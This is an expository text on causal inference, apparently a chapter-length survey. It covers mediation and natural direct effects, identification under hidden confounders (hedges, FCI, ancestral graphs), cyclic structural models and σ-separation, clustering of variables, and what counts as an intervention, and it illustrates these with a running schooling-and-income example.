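The indirect effect is the change in income when schooling stays at 0 in the income equation but each person's rank is set to what it would have been with schooling of 1. It has no controlled version, because fixing variables can block the path through rank but not the arrow X→Y.

Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when on a certain drug, and the drug works only in combination with aspirin. The natural direct effect of the drug on this patient is zero, because without the drug the patient would take no aspirin for it to work with. The controlled direct effect is not zero if the doctor fixes aspirin at a positive dose.

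### The missing 0.1

In the original worked example, the natural direct effect is 0.4 and the natural indirect effect is 0.3, which add up to the total of 0.7. Now suppose schooling pays more at higher ranks:

Y = 0.4X + 0.6M + 0.2XM + 0.8Z + U_Y.

The controlled direct effect becomes 0.4 + 0.2m, so there is a different one for each rank. It is 0.6 at rank 1, 0 at rank −2, and negative below that. For the natural effects, we need average income for each combination of schooling and natural rank:

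| Schooling in the income equation | Rank M(0), average 0 | Rank M(1), average 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Moving down the first column gives a natural direct effect of 0.4, and moving along the first row gives a natural indirect effect of 0.3. Moving from the top left to the bottom right gives a total effect of 0.8, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the direct and indirect effects.

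The missing amount is 0.2 × 1 × 0.5, the extra return to the added schooling due to the increase in rank. It arises only when schooling and rank both change, but each natural effect changes only one of them.

One can still make the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect by adding the 0.1 interaction to either one. Robins and colleagues give both options. Changing schooling first and rank second gives a direct effect of 0.4 and an indirect effect of 0.4. The opposite order gives a direct effect of 0.5 and an indirect effect of 0.3. The share of the effect that runs through rank is therefore either 50% or 37.5%, and nothing in the model favours one over the other. Reporting the interaction separately seems more informative. Pearl states the same fact as an identity, in which the total effect equals the natural direct effect minus the natural indirect effect of the *reverse* change,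 here 0.4 − (−0.4). In linear models, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the total effect is the sum of the natural direct and indirect effects.

Subtracting a controlled direct effect from the total effect is a worse way to measure the indirect effect, because the result can be nonzero even when no indirect path exists. If schooling had no influence on rank, its total effect would be 0.4, but its controlled direct effect at rank 1 would still be 0.6, so the subtraction would give an indirect effect of −0.2.

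### Two incompatible worlds

Y(1, M(0)) is the income a person would have with schooling set to 1 and rank set to the value it would take with schooling 0. Nobody can have both amounts of schooling. Robins and Richardson (2010) explain in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* that to observe this income, an experimenter would have to set schooling to 0, record the rank, return the person to their original state, and then set schooling to 1 and rank to the recorded value. This is usually impossible.

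In an SCM with independent noise, the data nevertheless determine the answer. Pearl's *mediation formula* for the natural direct effect, written here with wealth as the covariate, is

Σ_z Σ_m [E(Y | X = 1, m, z) − E(Y | X = 0, m, z)] P(m | X = 0, z) P(z).

It averages the controlled direct effects over the ranks people would have with schooling 0. The derivation requires Y(1, m) to be independent of M(0), given wealth. This is a *cross-world* assumption, because Y(1, m) sets schooling to 1 while M(0) sets it to 0. Independent noise guarantees this independence, but a weaker model due to Robins does not, because it makes assumptions only about what happens within a single world.

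Without the assumption, the data only bound the natural direct effect. Suppose a trial randomises tutoring. Without tutoring, half the students pass an exam and 40% of all students later find a job. With tutoring, 80% of those who pass and 40% of those who fail find a job. Under the assumption, the mediation formula gives ½ × 80% + ½ × 40% = 60%, so tutoring has a natural direct effect of 20 percentage points. The bounds that Robins and Richardson derived for the weaker model run from −10 to +50 points, so the effect could be negative or positive.

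Whether this matters depends on whether the cross-world assumption could plausibly fail when everything testable holds. Robins and colleagues construct such a case around river blindness. The drug ivermectin treats the disease, but in some patients it sets off an immune reaction that damages the eye. Researchers select people for a trial that assigns the drug at random and also gives participants access to a clinic, which treats the reaction. Outside the trial, people can buy the drug from shops but have no clinic. Some people are more willing than others to accept medical care of any kind. With invented percentages, the risk of poor vision might be:

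| | Takes the drug outside the trial | Risk with drug, no clinic | Risk with drug and clinic | Risk without drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing half | Yes | 40% | 20% | 50% |
| Unwilling half | No | 40% | 40% | 50% |

The natural direct effect of being in the trial is the change in risk it would cause if people took the drug exactly when they would have outside the trial. The willing half go from 40% to 20% and the unwilling half stay at 50%, so the average risk drops 10 points, from 45% to 35%. The people who choose the drug are the ones who would use the clinic, but the mediation formula treats them as typical. It uses the average risk among trial participants who got the drug, 30%, and so gives an effect of only 5 points.

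Willingness does not confound the drug and vision in either setting. Outside the trial, it affects who takes the drug but has no other effect on their vision, because there is no clinic. Inside the trial, it affects who uses the clinic but not who gets the drug. The controlled direct effects are therefore correct, and an experiment that randomised both trial membership and the drug would confirm them. No experiment on trial membership, the drug and vision could reveal the error in the natural effect.

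### Replies to the objection

Critics who hold that a scientific claim must be open to experimental test consider this a fatal flaw. Robins and Richardson are more cautious. They point out that many experiments that are possible in principle are unethical or infeasible, and that the experiments people do carry out rest on untestable assumptions of their own, so the distinction between testable and untestable effects is less clear than it seems.

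Pearl answers with the slogan "causation before manipulation" and with practical uses. A manufacturer might want to know whether a drug would still work if it no longer caused headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin. Removing this side effect would stop the drug from changing aspirin use, but patients would still take aspirin for other headaches, so fixing everyone's aspirin at one dose wouldn't answer the manufacturer's question. In a comment on the blog post *Causal mediation*, Pearl also argued that it is useful to know how far cholesterol mediates between diet and heart disease before anyone can control cholesterol, because this helps decide whether to develop a way to control it. These examples make a good case that natural effects are worth knowing, but they don't make the cross-world assumption any more likely to be true.

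A second reply is to change the definition. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) has the mediator "arise randomly" from its distribution under the baseline treatment, instead of giving each person their own baseline value. An experiment can do this by setting schooling to 1 and assigning ranks by lottery in the proportions that schooling 0 would produce. These effects are now usually called *interventional* direct effects. In the river-blindness example, the interventional effect is a reduction of 5 points, which the mediation formula gives correctly. But this effect is calculated as if a random half of the population took the drug, and the half who would actually take it benefit more. Robins and Richardson therefore object to calling it a natural direct effect.

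The third reply is to split the treatment into parts. Robins and colleagues consider a trial in which some smokers quit, with high blood pressure as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. Suppose that nicotine affects heart attacks only by raising blood pressure, and that the other toxins in cigarettes don't affect blood pressure. A smoker of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of a non-smoker and all the other harms of smoking, so their outcome would be Y(1, M(0)). If there is also no confounding between blood pressure and heart attacks, the mediation formula predicts the heart-attack rate for nicotine-free cigarettes from a trial in which nobody smoked them. Once these cigarettes go on sale, a new trial can test the prediction and could refute it. This approach doesn't require defining an intervention on blood pressure.

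Something similar would have exposed the error in the river-blindness example. Offering the clinic to people outside the trial separates the clinic from the random assignment of the drug. These people would have to decide about the drug before hearing of the clinic, because knowing about the clinic might change their decision.

Splitting the treatment is the most convincing reply where it is possible, because it replaces an impossible experiment with a feasible one. But it is demanding, as the example of schooling shows. A diploma might affect income only through promotion, but what people learn at school presumably helps them both to get promoted and to earn more at a given rank. No part of schooling would then affect income without also affecting rank.

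### Effects along a single path

Natural effects divide the effect of schooling into two routes. Pearl generalises them to *path-specific effects*, in which a change passes along chosen arrows while every other arrow carries the value it would have had without the change. A unit of family wealth raises income by 1.5, of which 0.8 comes through Z→Y, 0.4 through Z→X→Y and 0.3 through Z→X→M→Y. To isolate the last route, schooling changes with the new wealth and rank changes with the new schooling, but income is calculated from the old wealth, the old schooling and the new rank. Holding variables fixed can't isolate this route, because schooling and rank both have to change.

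Wright's path rule gives these effects in linear models. In general, however, data may not determine them, even if all noise terms are independent. The effect along the last route uses schooling's new value for rank but its old value for income, so calculating it requires knowing how the same person's schooling would differ between two levels of wealth. A variable in this position is called a "recanting witness".

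The confidence example has the same problem, with L as the witness. The natural direct effect of schooling, with rank as the mediator, involves both L(1) and L(0), a person's confidence with and without the extra schooling. Suppose L(0) has mean 0, L(1) has mean 1, both have variance 1, M = L + U_M, and income is now L × M + U_Y. The natural direct effect is 0 if schooling adds exactly 1 to everyone's confidence, and −1 if L(0) and L(1) are independent. Robins and Richardson show that either assumption would identify the effect, but both fit the same data, and they advise against adopting one just to get an answer.

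Where no such conflict arises, there is a compact formula. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, arrange interventions in a hierarchy. An ordinary intervention sets a variable to one value for all its effects, while an intervention on edges can send a different value along each outgoing arrow. The *edge g-formula* is the truncated factorisation with a separate value of X for each arrow. For schooling 1 on the arrow to income and 0 on the arrow to rank, it gives

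P(y) = Σ_z Σ_m P(z) P(m | X = 0) P(y | X = 1, m, z).

With the interaction term included, the mean of this distribution is the 0.4 in the table above. The front-door formula also uses different values of X in different factors, and Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that it too involves the edge g-formula. In their hierarchy, the dispute is between Robins's weaker model, which corresponds to the ordinary g-formula, and Pearl's model with independent noise, which corresponds to the edge g-formula.

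### How strong is an arrow?

A coefficient of 0.4 depends on the units of schooling and income, and nonlinear models have no single coefficient. *Mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, is another simple measure of strength, but it includes confounding. If X and Y are both copies of a fair coin Z, their mutual information is one bit although neither affects the other. *Conditional* mutual information given Z removes the confounding but can also remove the effect. If X copies Z and Y copies X, it is zero even though X alone determines Y. Average effects can also miss causes. If Y is the "exclusive or" of two fair coins, meaning it is 1 exactly when they differ, each coin affects Y but has an average effect of zero.

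Dominik Janzing and colleagues proposed a different measure in 2013, which Ghassami and Kiyavash (2017), in *Interaction Information for Causal Inference*, restate. Imagine cutting the arrow X→Y and feeding the equation for Y a random value X′ drawn from the overall distribution of X. The strength of the arrow is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the original joint distribution and the one after the cut. If Z stands for the other parents of Y, this is

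Σ P(x, y, z) log [ P(y | x, z) / Σ_x′ P(y | x′, z) P(x′) ].

In the chain of copies, the arrow X→Y has a strength of one bit, as it should. The probabilities have to come from the equation for Y, because the data never contain a case where X and Z differ. The arrow from each coin in the last example also has a strength of one bit. If X is the only parent of Y, the strength of X→Y equals the mutual information between X and Y.

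If the noise in the worked example is normal, the arrow from schooling to income has a strength of ½ log₂(1 + 0.4² × 2) ≈ 0.20 bits, where 2 is the variance of schooling. The arrow from rank has a strength of 0.31 bits, and the arrow from wealth 0.36 bits. The conditional mutual information between schooling and income, given rank and wealth, is only 0.09 bits. Ghassami and Kiyavash note that in graphs of three joined variables, the conditional mutual information is never more than the strength of the arrow.

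The arrow's strength depends on the population as well as the mechanism. If everyone had nearly the same schooling, the strength would be close to zero, even though an extra year would still add 0.4 to anyone's income with rank held fixed.

### Changing circumstances instead of equations

All the definitions of direct effects so far change a variable by overriding its equation. Peña (2026), in *Backtracking Direct, Indirect and Total Effects*, keeps the equations and changes the noise instead. Suppose employees start working from home because their commute or caring duties have changed. Those changes may also affect their productivity directly, and an intervention that sent everyone home would not capture that effect.

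The analyst first specifies how each person's circumstances might change, using a probability distribution over new noise values given their current ones. For the *backtracking direct effect*, the analyst draws new noise values for people who now work in the office and keeps only the draws in which they work from home but spend as much time collaborating with colleagues as before. The effect is the average change in productivity over those draws. The *backtracking indirect effect* uses the draws in which people stay in the office but collaborate as much as they would have at home. The total effect uses every draw in which they switch to working from home.

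In Peña's numerical example, X, U_M and U_Y are fair coins coded 0 or 1. M is 1 if X and U_M differ and 0 otherwise, and Y = X + M + U_Y. The natural direct effect is 1. The backtracking direct effect is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 if the change in circumstances lowers the average of U_Y from 0.5 to 0.15, and 1.35 if it raises the average to 0.85. Peña regards this dependence as an advantage because a company can compare policies, such as a commuting subsidy or help with childcare, by representing each with a distribution.

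The backtracking and natural effects coincide under fairly strict conditions, for instance if the new circumstances have the same overall distribution as the old, each noise term changes independently of the others, and the mediator's noise is a fair coin. Otherwise, a nonzero backtracking direct effect is not evidence of an arrow from X to Y. If X were dropped from the equation for Y in Peña's example, the natural direct effect would be 0, but the first policy would still give a backtracking direct effect of −0.35, all of it from the change in U_Y. Peña separates this part from the effect of X itself, which is the only part needed to tell whether X acts directly on Y.

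## Hidden common causes, feedback loops and merged variables

Suppose a survey records schooling, rank, income and credit scores, but not family wealth. Wealth then becomes part of the noise, and the worked example reads

- X = U′_X, where U′_X = U_Z + U_X
- M = 0.5X + U_M
- Y = 0.4X + 0.6M + U′_Y, where U′_Y = 0.8U_Z + U_Y
- S = X + Y + U_S.

The new noise terms for schooling and income both contain U_Z, so they are no longer independent. Their covariance is 0.8. A *double-headed arrow* X↔Y marks this dependence on the graph and means that something outside the graph affects both variables.

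### Hiding a variable step by step

The *latent projection* is the general recipe for removing hidden variables from a graph. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, extend it to graphs with feedback loops. For any two variables A and B that remain, it has two rules:

1. Draw A→B if a directed path leads from A to B and every variable in between is hidden.
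2. Draw A↔B if some hidden variable has directed paths to both A and B, again with only hidden variables in between.

When wealth (Z) is hidden, the first rule keeps the five arrows among the other variables and adds none, because Z has no parents. The second rule replaces Z's arrows to schooling and income with X↔Y. Rank and the credit score get no double-headed arrow because wealth reaches them only through observed variables.

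Hiding schooling changes the graph more than hiding wealth does. It adds the arrow Z→S as well as the Z→M noted earlier, and double-headed arrows between each pair of rank, income and the credit score.

d-separation works as before on the projected graph, with a collider now being any node where two arrowheads meet. An intervention on a variable deletes both kinds of arrow pointing into it. Bongers and colleagues show that it makes no difference whether one intervenes first or projects first. The projection can contain an arrow that the equations no longer need, however. In the cancelling version of the worked example, hiding rank leaves the arrow X→Y, although X has dropped out of the equation for Y.

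### An arrow and a double-headed arrow between the same pair

With wealth hidden, both X→Y and X↔Y join schooling and income, the pattern mentioned earlier in which observational data do not determine the effect. To see why, let c be the covariance of the two noise terms, and write

Y = (0.8 − c/2)X + 0.6M + U′_Y.

If the noise is normal and U′_Y has variance 1.32 + c²/2, every value of c gives the same joint distribution of schooling, rank, income and credit score. But the total effect of schooling on income is 1.1 − c/2, which is 0.7 in the worked example (c = 0.8), 1.1 if there is no hidden common cause (c = 0), and zero if c = 2.2.

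This is the smallest example of a hedge, the pattern that rules out a formula for an effect. *Invariance of Clustering Operations in Causal Effect Identification* (Nykänen, Tabell and colleagues, 2026) defines a hedge as two groups of variables, one inside the other. Within each group, double-headed arrows connect all the variables, directly or through other members, and each variable has at most one child. The treatment belongs only to the larger group. Both groups have the same end points (members with no children in the group), each of which is the outcome or one of its ancestors. Here the larger group is {X, Y}, the smaller is {Y}, and the end point of both is Y.

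Without the arrow X→Y, schooling would be an end point of the larger group but not of the smaller one, so the two groups would not form a hedge. This is why the front-door formula works when the whole effect runs through a mediator.

Some other effects can still be computed when wealth is hidden. The effect of schooling on rank is still the regression slope, 0.5. Adjusting for schooling still gives the effects of rank on income, rank on credit score and income on credit score. Only the effects of schooling on income and on credit score can no longer be computed.

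### Joined without a direct cause

When some variables are hidden, two others can be inseparable even though neither directly causes the other. The obvious case is when the two have a hidden common cause, but it can also happen when they have no common cause.

Suppose a survey records only distance to college D, schooling X and income Y, with wealth hidden. As before, distance accounts for half the variance of U_X and affects income only through schooling. (Score it so that a higher value means a closer college.) The projected graph is D→X→Y with X↔Y added, so nothing joins D and Y. Yet neither available conditioning set separates them:

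- Without conditioning, income rises by 0.7 for each unit of distance, through schooling.
- Given schooling, income falls by 0.53 for each unit of distance. People who live near a college but have only average schooling tend to come from poorer families.

Verma and Pearl call a path like D→X←Z→Y an *inducing path*. A path between A and B is inducing if every observed variable between its endpoints is a collider on the path, and every collider on the path is an ancestor of A or B. They proved that an inducing path connects A and B if and only if no set of observed variables separates them.

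The example shows the idea of the proof. Conditioning on a collider opens the path there, and leaving it out opens a detour along the arrows from the collider to A or B. The proof also gives a shortcut for checking a pair, because if the observed ancestors of A and B together do not separate them, no other observed set will. Without hidden variables, the parents are enough for this check.

An edge in a skeleton learned from data therefore means only that the two variables are inseparable. A researcher who ran the PC algorithm on this survey would find an edge between distance and income, and might wrongly conclude that distance directly affects income.

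### What ancestral graphs record

Thomas Richardson and Peter Spirtes introduced *ancestral graphs* in 2002 to represent what we can learn from observed variables when others are hidden. In the version used here, an edge joins every inseparable pair, and the marks at its ends show which variable is an ancestor of which. In the distance example, there is an arrow D→Y because distance affects income, though only through schooling. An arrow in an ancestral graph can therefore represent an indirect cause, and the two variables may also share a hidden common cause.

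The FCI algorithm ("fast causal inference"), which Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Richardson published in 1995, tries to find the arrowheads and tails shared by all ancestral graphs with the same independences. Like PC, it assumes faithfulness and starts by deleting edges, but it needs extra tests because, with hidden common causes, a variable's neighbours may not include a separating set. A small circle at the end of an edge means that the data don't determine whether that end is an arrowhead or a tail.

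Suppose a survey records all five variables in the worked example, but the researcher is unwilling to assume that nothing else is hidden. With perfect knowledge of the independences, FCI gives these results:

| Mark | Meaning | Edges in the worked example |
|---|---|---|
| A→B | A causes B, perhaps indirectly, and B does not cause A | X→S, Y→S |
| A∘→B | B does not cause A; A may or may not cause B | Z∘→Y, X∘→Y, M∘→Y |
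| A∘–∘B | Either may cause the other, or neither | Z∘–∘X, X∘–∘M |
| A↔B | Neither causes the other, and they have a hidden common cause | None |

PC found five arrows in this example, including X→Y. FCI cannot confirm that schooling has any effect on income, because the same independences would also follow from a graph in which schooling affects wealth and rank, while three hidden variables link income to wealth, schooling and rank.

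FCI establishes that income affects the credit score, and the independences rule out a hidden common cause of the two. If there were one, income would be a collider between wealth and that hidden cause. Wealth and the credit score would then be dependent given schooling and income, but they are independent.

FCI can sometimes establish that a correlation is due entirely to a hidden common cause. In the earlier example of night lights and short-sighted children, suppose the researcher also records the brightness of the street, which affects only whether parents leave a light on, and the child's time outdoors, which affects only eyesight. Street brightness is related to the night light but independent of the child's eyesight, so the night light cannot be affecting eyesight. Time outdoors is likewise related to eyesight but independent of the night light, so eyesight cannot be affecting the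 light. The correlation must therefore come from a hidden common cause, in this case the parents' eyesight. Verma and Pearl introduced the double-headed link for such cases, which no DAG over the observed variables alone can represent.

With only distance, schooling and income, in contrast, FCI finds no independences and leaves a circle at every end.

### A loop with two variables

Feedback is a different departure from the conventions. Suppose income Y improves health H, and health in turn raises income:

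- Y = 0.5H + U_Y
- H = 0.4Y + U_H.

There is no first variable to compute, so the two equations have to be solved together. Substituting the second into the first gives Y = 0.2Y + 0.5U_H + U_Y, and therefore

- Y = (U_Y + 0.5U_H)/0.8
- H = (U_H + 0.4U_Y)/0.8.

A person with U_Y = 1 and U_H = 2 has an income of 2.5 and a health score of 3. Intervening still means replacing an equation, so do(H = 1) replaces the equation for health with H = 1, and this person's income becomes 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. In general, each unit of health adds 0.5 to income.

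If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, regressing income on health gives a slope of about 0.78. There is no hidden common cause, but U_Y, the noise in the income equation, affects health through income and is therefore correlated with it. A gap between the regression slope and the effect of an intervention would point to a common cause in an acyclic graph, but not when the two variables are on the same loop.

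Passive data on these two variables can't reveal the loop either. Bongers and colleagues show that an acyclic model can reproduce the joint distribution if the noise is normal. Here, one such model has the single arrow Y→H with a coefficient of 0.72. An experiment that sets income would distinguish the two models, because health would change by 0.4 per unit of income in the model with the loop and by 0.72 in the acyclic one.

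### Unrolling the loop over time

Bongers and colleagues point out that the processes behind such systems are acyclic over time, and that loops can appear when a model describes only their equilibrium. Income this year affects health next year, and health this year affects income next year. Giving each variable a separate node for each year *unrolls* the loop into a DAG. If the person above starts at zero and the noise stays at 1 and 2, the values approach the equilibrium:

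| Year | Income | Health |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 2.4 | 2.88 |
| Equilibrium | 2.5 | 3 |

All the methods for DAGs apply to the unrolled graph, but using it requires measurements frequent enough to capture each step. The cyclic model needs only one measurement per person, taken after the process has settled.

The cyclic model also depends on the noise staying the same while the process settles. If everyone drew new, independent noise each year, income and health in the same year would depend on different draws and so be uncorrelated. In the equilibrium model, their correlation is 0.75.

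The process may never reach a solution to the equations. With coefficients of 2 and 1 in place of 0.5 and 0.4, the same person's equations have the solution Y = −5 and H = −3, but income and health grow without limit if they start at zero.

### Loops without a solution, or with several

If both coefficients were 1, adding the two equations would give U_Y + U_H = 0, which is false for practically everyone, so there would be no equilibrium. Other loops have several equilibria. In an example from Bongers and colleagues, A = B − B² + E² and B = A. If E = 2, the variables can both be 2 or both be −2, and the model doesn't determine which.

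A model can also have a unique solution and lose it under an intervention. The same paper gives the equations

- X₁ = X₂ + E₁
- X₂ = X₁ + X₃ + E₂
- X₃ = −X₁ + E₃.

Substituting the third equation into the second cancels X₁ and leaves X₂ = E₂ + E₃, which then gives X₁ and X₃. If X₃ is set to 1, the first two equations become X₁ = X₂ + E₁ and X₂ = X₁ + 1 + E₂, which have a solution only if E₁ + E₂ = −1. With normal noise, this has probability zero. If X₂ is also set to 1, there is a solution again, with X₁ = 1 + E₁.

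Arrows in a cyclic model can be misleading even when the model has a solution. Suppose X₂ = X₂, which allows any value, and X₄ = X₂. Let X₁ equal 1 if X₂ = X₃, and X₁ + 1 otherwise. No number equals itself plus one, so every solution has X₂ = X₃. Setting X₃ to 5 therefore makes X₄ equal 5, although no directed path leads from X₃ to X₄.

Bongers and colleagues avoid all these problems by considering only *simple* models. A model is simple if, for every subset of its variables, the equations for that subset have exactly one solution for any values of the other variables (leaving aside noise values with probability zero). The loop between income and health is simple, but the three-variable model isn't, because the equations for X₁ and X₂ have no solution once X₃ is fixed. Every acyclic model is simple, and a simple model stays simple after any intervention and after hiding any of its variables.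 A simple model can still be unstable, as the loop with coefficients 2 and 1 is.

### Why d-separation fails

Simple models can still violate d-separation. In a counterexample that Spirtes gave in the 1990s, all noise is standard normal and

- X₁ = E₁
- X₂ = E₂
- X₃ = X₁X₄ + E₃
- X₄ = X₂X₃ + E₄.

The graph has the arrows X₁→X₃ and X₂→X₄, and a feedback loop between X₃ and X₄. Conditioning on X₃ and X₄ blocks both paths between X₁ and X₂. For example, X₃ blocks the path X₁→X₃→X₄←X₂ because it is a non-collider in the conditioning set.

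Nevertheless, X₁ and X₂ are dependent given X₃ and X₄. Writing φ for the normal density, the joint density is

φ(x₁) φ(x₂) φ(x₃ − x₁x₄) φ(x₄ − x₂x₃) |1 − x₁x₂|.

The last factor comes from solving the loop, and it makes x₁ and x₂ dependent even when x₃ and x₄ are fixed. In a linear loop the corresponding factor is a constant, like the 0.8 in the income example, so it causes no such dependence. According to Bongers and colleagues, d-separation still holds for linear models with a unique solution if each equation has noise and the noise has a density. It also holds for discrete variables under a further condition on the solutions.

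For simple models in general, the correct rule is *σ-separation*, which Patrick Forré and Joris Mooij introduced in 2017. Its one difference from d-separation is that a non-collider in the conditioning set blocks a path only if the path has an arrow from the non-collider to a variable that isn't on a loop with it. In the counterexample, X₃ points only to X₄, which is on the same loop, so the path stays open.

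Replacing the loop with double-headed arrows gives the same result. Every variable that points into the loop gets an arrow to each of the loop's members, and a double-headed arrow joins each pair of members. Ordinary d-separation on the new graph then matches σ-separation on the old one. In the counterexample, this adds X₁→X₄ and X₂→X₃ and replaces the loop with X₃↔X₄.

Many algorithms for learning acyclic graphs also work for simple cyclic models with little or no change. FCI is one of them, although in a cyclic model it may join two variables in its output because they lie on the same loop.

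### Drawing several variables as one

Researchers often draw one node for a group of variables, such as "health" or "job history". The merged node keeps every arrow between a member of the group and an outside variable. Whether merging is harmless depends on the group.

The first danger of merging variables is creating a loop. In the worked example, wealth affects schooling and schooling affects rank, so merging wealth and rank would make schooling both an effect and a cause of the merged node. Only four of the ten pairs can be merged without creating a loop: Z with X, X with M, M with Y, and Y with S.

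Merging can also create a false path. Suppose exercise improves fitness and eyesight affects driving, with no other arrows. Merging fitness and eyesight into "health" gives exercise→health→driving. If an unmeasured variable, willpower, affects both exercise and fitness, the merged graph also has a double-headed arrow between exercise and health. That creates a hedge, so the effect of exercise on driving, which is zero in the original graph, can't be computed from the merged graph.

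Nykänen and colleagues rule out both problems by requiring a group to be *coherent*. Every outside parent of the group must have a directed path, running only through the group, to every outside child. Parents here include hidden variables that affect both a variable in the group and one outside it. Merging a coherent group creates no loops and no new directed paths between outside variables.

If merging creates no loop, any effect between two outside variables that is computable in the merged graph is also computable in the original, by the same formula with the group's variables in place of the merged one. But an effect that is computable in the original may not be computable in the merged graph, even when the group is coherent. In the earlier training programme example, enrolment affects employment only through a certificate, while hidden job prospects affect both enrolment and employment.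 With an arrow added from employment to later income, the front-door formula gives the effect of enrolment on later income. Merging the certificate and employment into "career success" puts both an arrow and a double-headed arrow between enrolment and the merged node, so the formula no longer applies and the effect is not computable.

Nykänen and colleagues prove that a merge that creates no loop preserves the answer for a given effect if and only if it doesn't create a hedge where there was none. They also give three conditions, any one of which ensures that merging a coherent group preserves the answer for every effect between variables outside the group. The simplest is that no double-headed arrow connects a member of the group with a variable outside it. The other two allow such arrows if a single member receives all of them and every ordinary arrow from outside, and if further restrictions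 hold. The career-success group fails all three conditions because enrolment points to the certificate while the hidden prospects affect employment. The conditions aren't necessary, so a group that fails them may still be safe to merge.

Finding suitable groups by hand is impractical in a large graph. Tabell, Nykänen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Practical Clustering of Variables in Causal Graphs*, define groups called *conduits*, roughly the variables that lie between one set of related variables and another. Their algorithm finds every conduit in polynomial time. It typically took about 7 seconds on sparse random graphs with 150 variables and about 154 seconds on dense ones. Not every conduit is safe to merge, so the researcher still has to check the conditions above. In a graph of 76 variables with a moderate number of added double-headed arrows, the algorithm typically found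 88 conduits, of which 61 met those conditions.

They also applied the method to a 19-variable graph of car insurance claims, to which they had added two double-headed arrows. They asked how a driver's risk aversion and socioeconomic status affect the costs of the cars involved. Merging the 13 variables in between left a graph of seven nodes. In this smaller graph, the effects of risk aversion alone and of both variables jointly are computable, but the double-headed arrows make the effects of socioeconomic status alone impossible to compute. The merged group meets the simplest condition, so the same answers hold for the original 19 variables.

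## What an intervention in the model stands for in the world

The operation do(X = 1) replaces the equation for X and leaves the others unchanged. In practice, governments raise the school-leaving age, charities pay for scholarships, and parents move house to be near a good school. Every definition of an arrow or an effect relies on interventions, so it matters which of these actions, if any, amounts to do(X = 1).

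Deliberately choosing a variable's value is not enough to make the choice an intervention. Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, gives the example of parents deciding whether to send a child to an expensive school. Rich parents do so more often, and household wealth also improves exam results in other ways, so comparing the children of parents who chose differently overstates the school's effect on results. In the worked example, people who choose an extra year of schooling earn 1.1 more on average, but the schooling adds only 0.7.

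Woodward requires more of an intervention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a process I is an intervention on X with respect to Y if

- I alone determines the value of X;
- I does not affect Y except through X;
- nothing that causes I affects Y by a route that bypasses X;
- I leaves the other causes of Y unchanged, apart from those that X itself affects on the way to Y.

Handing out a pill fails the second condition if patients recover because of a placebo effect. The conditions are themselves causal, so they can't define causation in non-causal terms. But an experimenter can apply them without already knowing whether X affects Y, because they don't refer to that effect. The experimenter needs other causal knowledge, for example that the coin toss assigning the pills has no effect of its own on recovery. Critics of Woodward object that checking this would take further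 interventions, which would also need checking, and so on without end.

### An experiment that cannot fail

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented conversation. Omar has data on two variables, A and B. They have the same joint distribution as wealth and schooling in the worked example, if the noise there is normal. Sofia is sure that A causes B, and predicts that if Omar sets B to 5, A will keep its usual distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1.

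1. Omar tries something, and B ends up with a variance of 7. Sofia replies that this was not the intervention.
2. Omar tries something else. B is now always 5, but A is always 1. Sofia replies that Omar must have intervened on A as well.
3. On the third attempt, B is always 5 and A has its usual distribution. Sofia announces that the prediction was correct.

Sofia counts an action as do(B = 5) only if it fixes B at 5 and leaves the distribution of A unchanged. Any action that meets this description produces the predicted result, even if B causes A. Sofia may be right about the causal direction, but the experiment provides no evidence for it.

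Jørgensen and colleagues analyse such cases by separating actions in the world, each of which produces a distribution, from interventions in the model, each of which predicts one. An *interpretation* specifies which actions count as which interventions. A model is valid under an interpretation if every action that counts as an intervention produces the distribution the model predicts for that intervention.

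Reproducing the results of all the actions is a much weaker achievement. If every action changes the distribution, a graph with the variables in any order and an arrow between every pair can reproduce them, as long as the modeller may intervene on several variables at once.

### Four requirements that lead to a circle

Jørgensen and colleagues list four requirements that seem reasonable for any interpretation:

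- D1: if an action produces exactly the distribution that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: one action cannot count as two interventions with different predictions.
- D3: whether an action counts as an intervention doesn't depend on which other interventions the modeller is considering.
- D4: an action that creates dependencies the graph rules out doesn't count as any intervention.

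They prove that any interpretation with all four properties must be Sofia's, at least for actions that change the distribution.

1. By D4, the distribution that a produces has all the independences the graph implies. It therefore splits into one factor for each variable given its parents.
2. The modeller can then construct an intervention b that reproduces this distribution exactly, by replacing as many of the original factors as necessary.
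3. Add b to the list of interventions under consideration. By D1, a counts as b. By D3, a still counts as d.
4. By D2, b and d must make the same prediction. So d predicts exactly what a produced.

An action that counts as the intervention d therefore can't contradict the model's prediction for d, so no experiment can refute a model that fits the observational data, whichever way its arrows point.

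### The price of each way out

Dropping any of the requirements makes it possible for a model to fail, but each option has a cost:

| Requirement dropped | Which actions count | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| D1 | Only those that cut their targets off from their usual causes | An action that cuts off one variable and merely alters how another responds can refute a model that reproduces every result |
| D2 | Any action that changes the targets as specified, whatever else it changes | An action on two variables at once can do the same |
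| D3 | Some ambiguous actions, each assigned to the intervention that comes first on a ranked list | The verdict depends on which other interventions the modeller included |
| D4 | Actions that create new dependencies as well | A graph that joins every pair still cannot fail |
| D1 and D2 | Only the simplest action that changes the targets as specified | The verdict depends on the measure of simplicity |

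Without D2, Omar's second attempt counts as do(B = 5) and refutes Sofia's model, even if A does cause B. The rule can also favour the wrong direction. Suppose A is a fair coin that affects B, and B matches A 60% of the time. One available action sets B to 1 and also makes A equal 1 with probability 0.6, as do(B = 1) would if B caused A. If every available action matches the reverse graph in this way, B→A passes and A→B fails.

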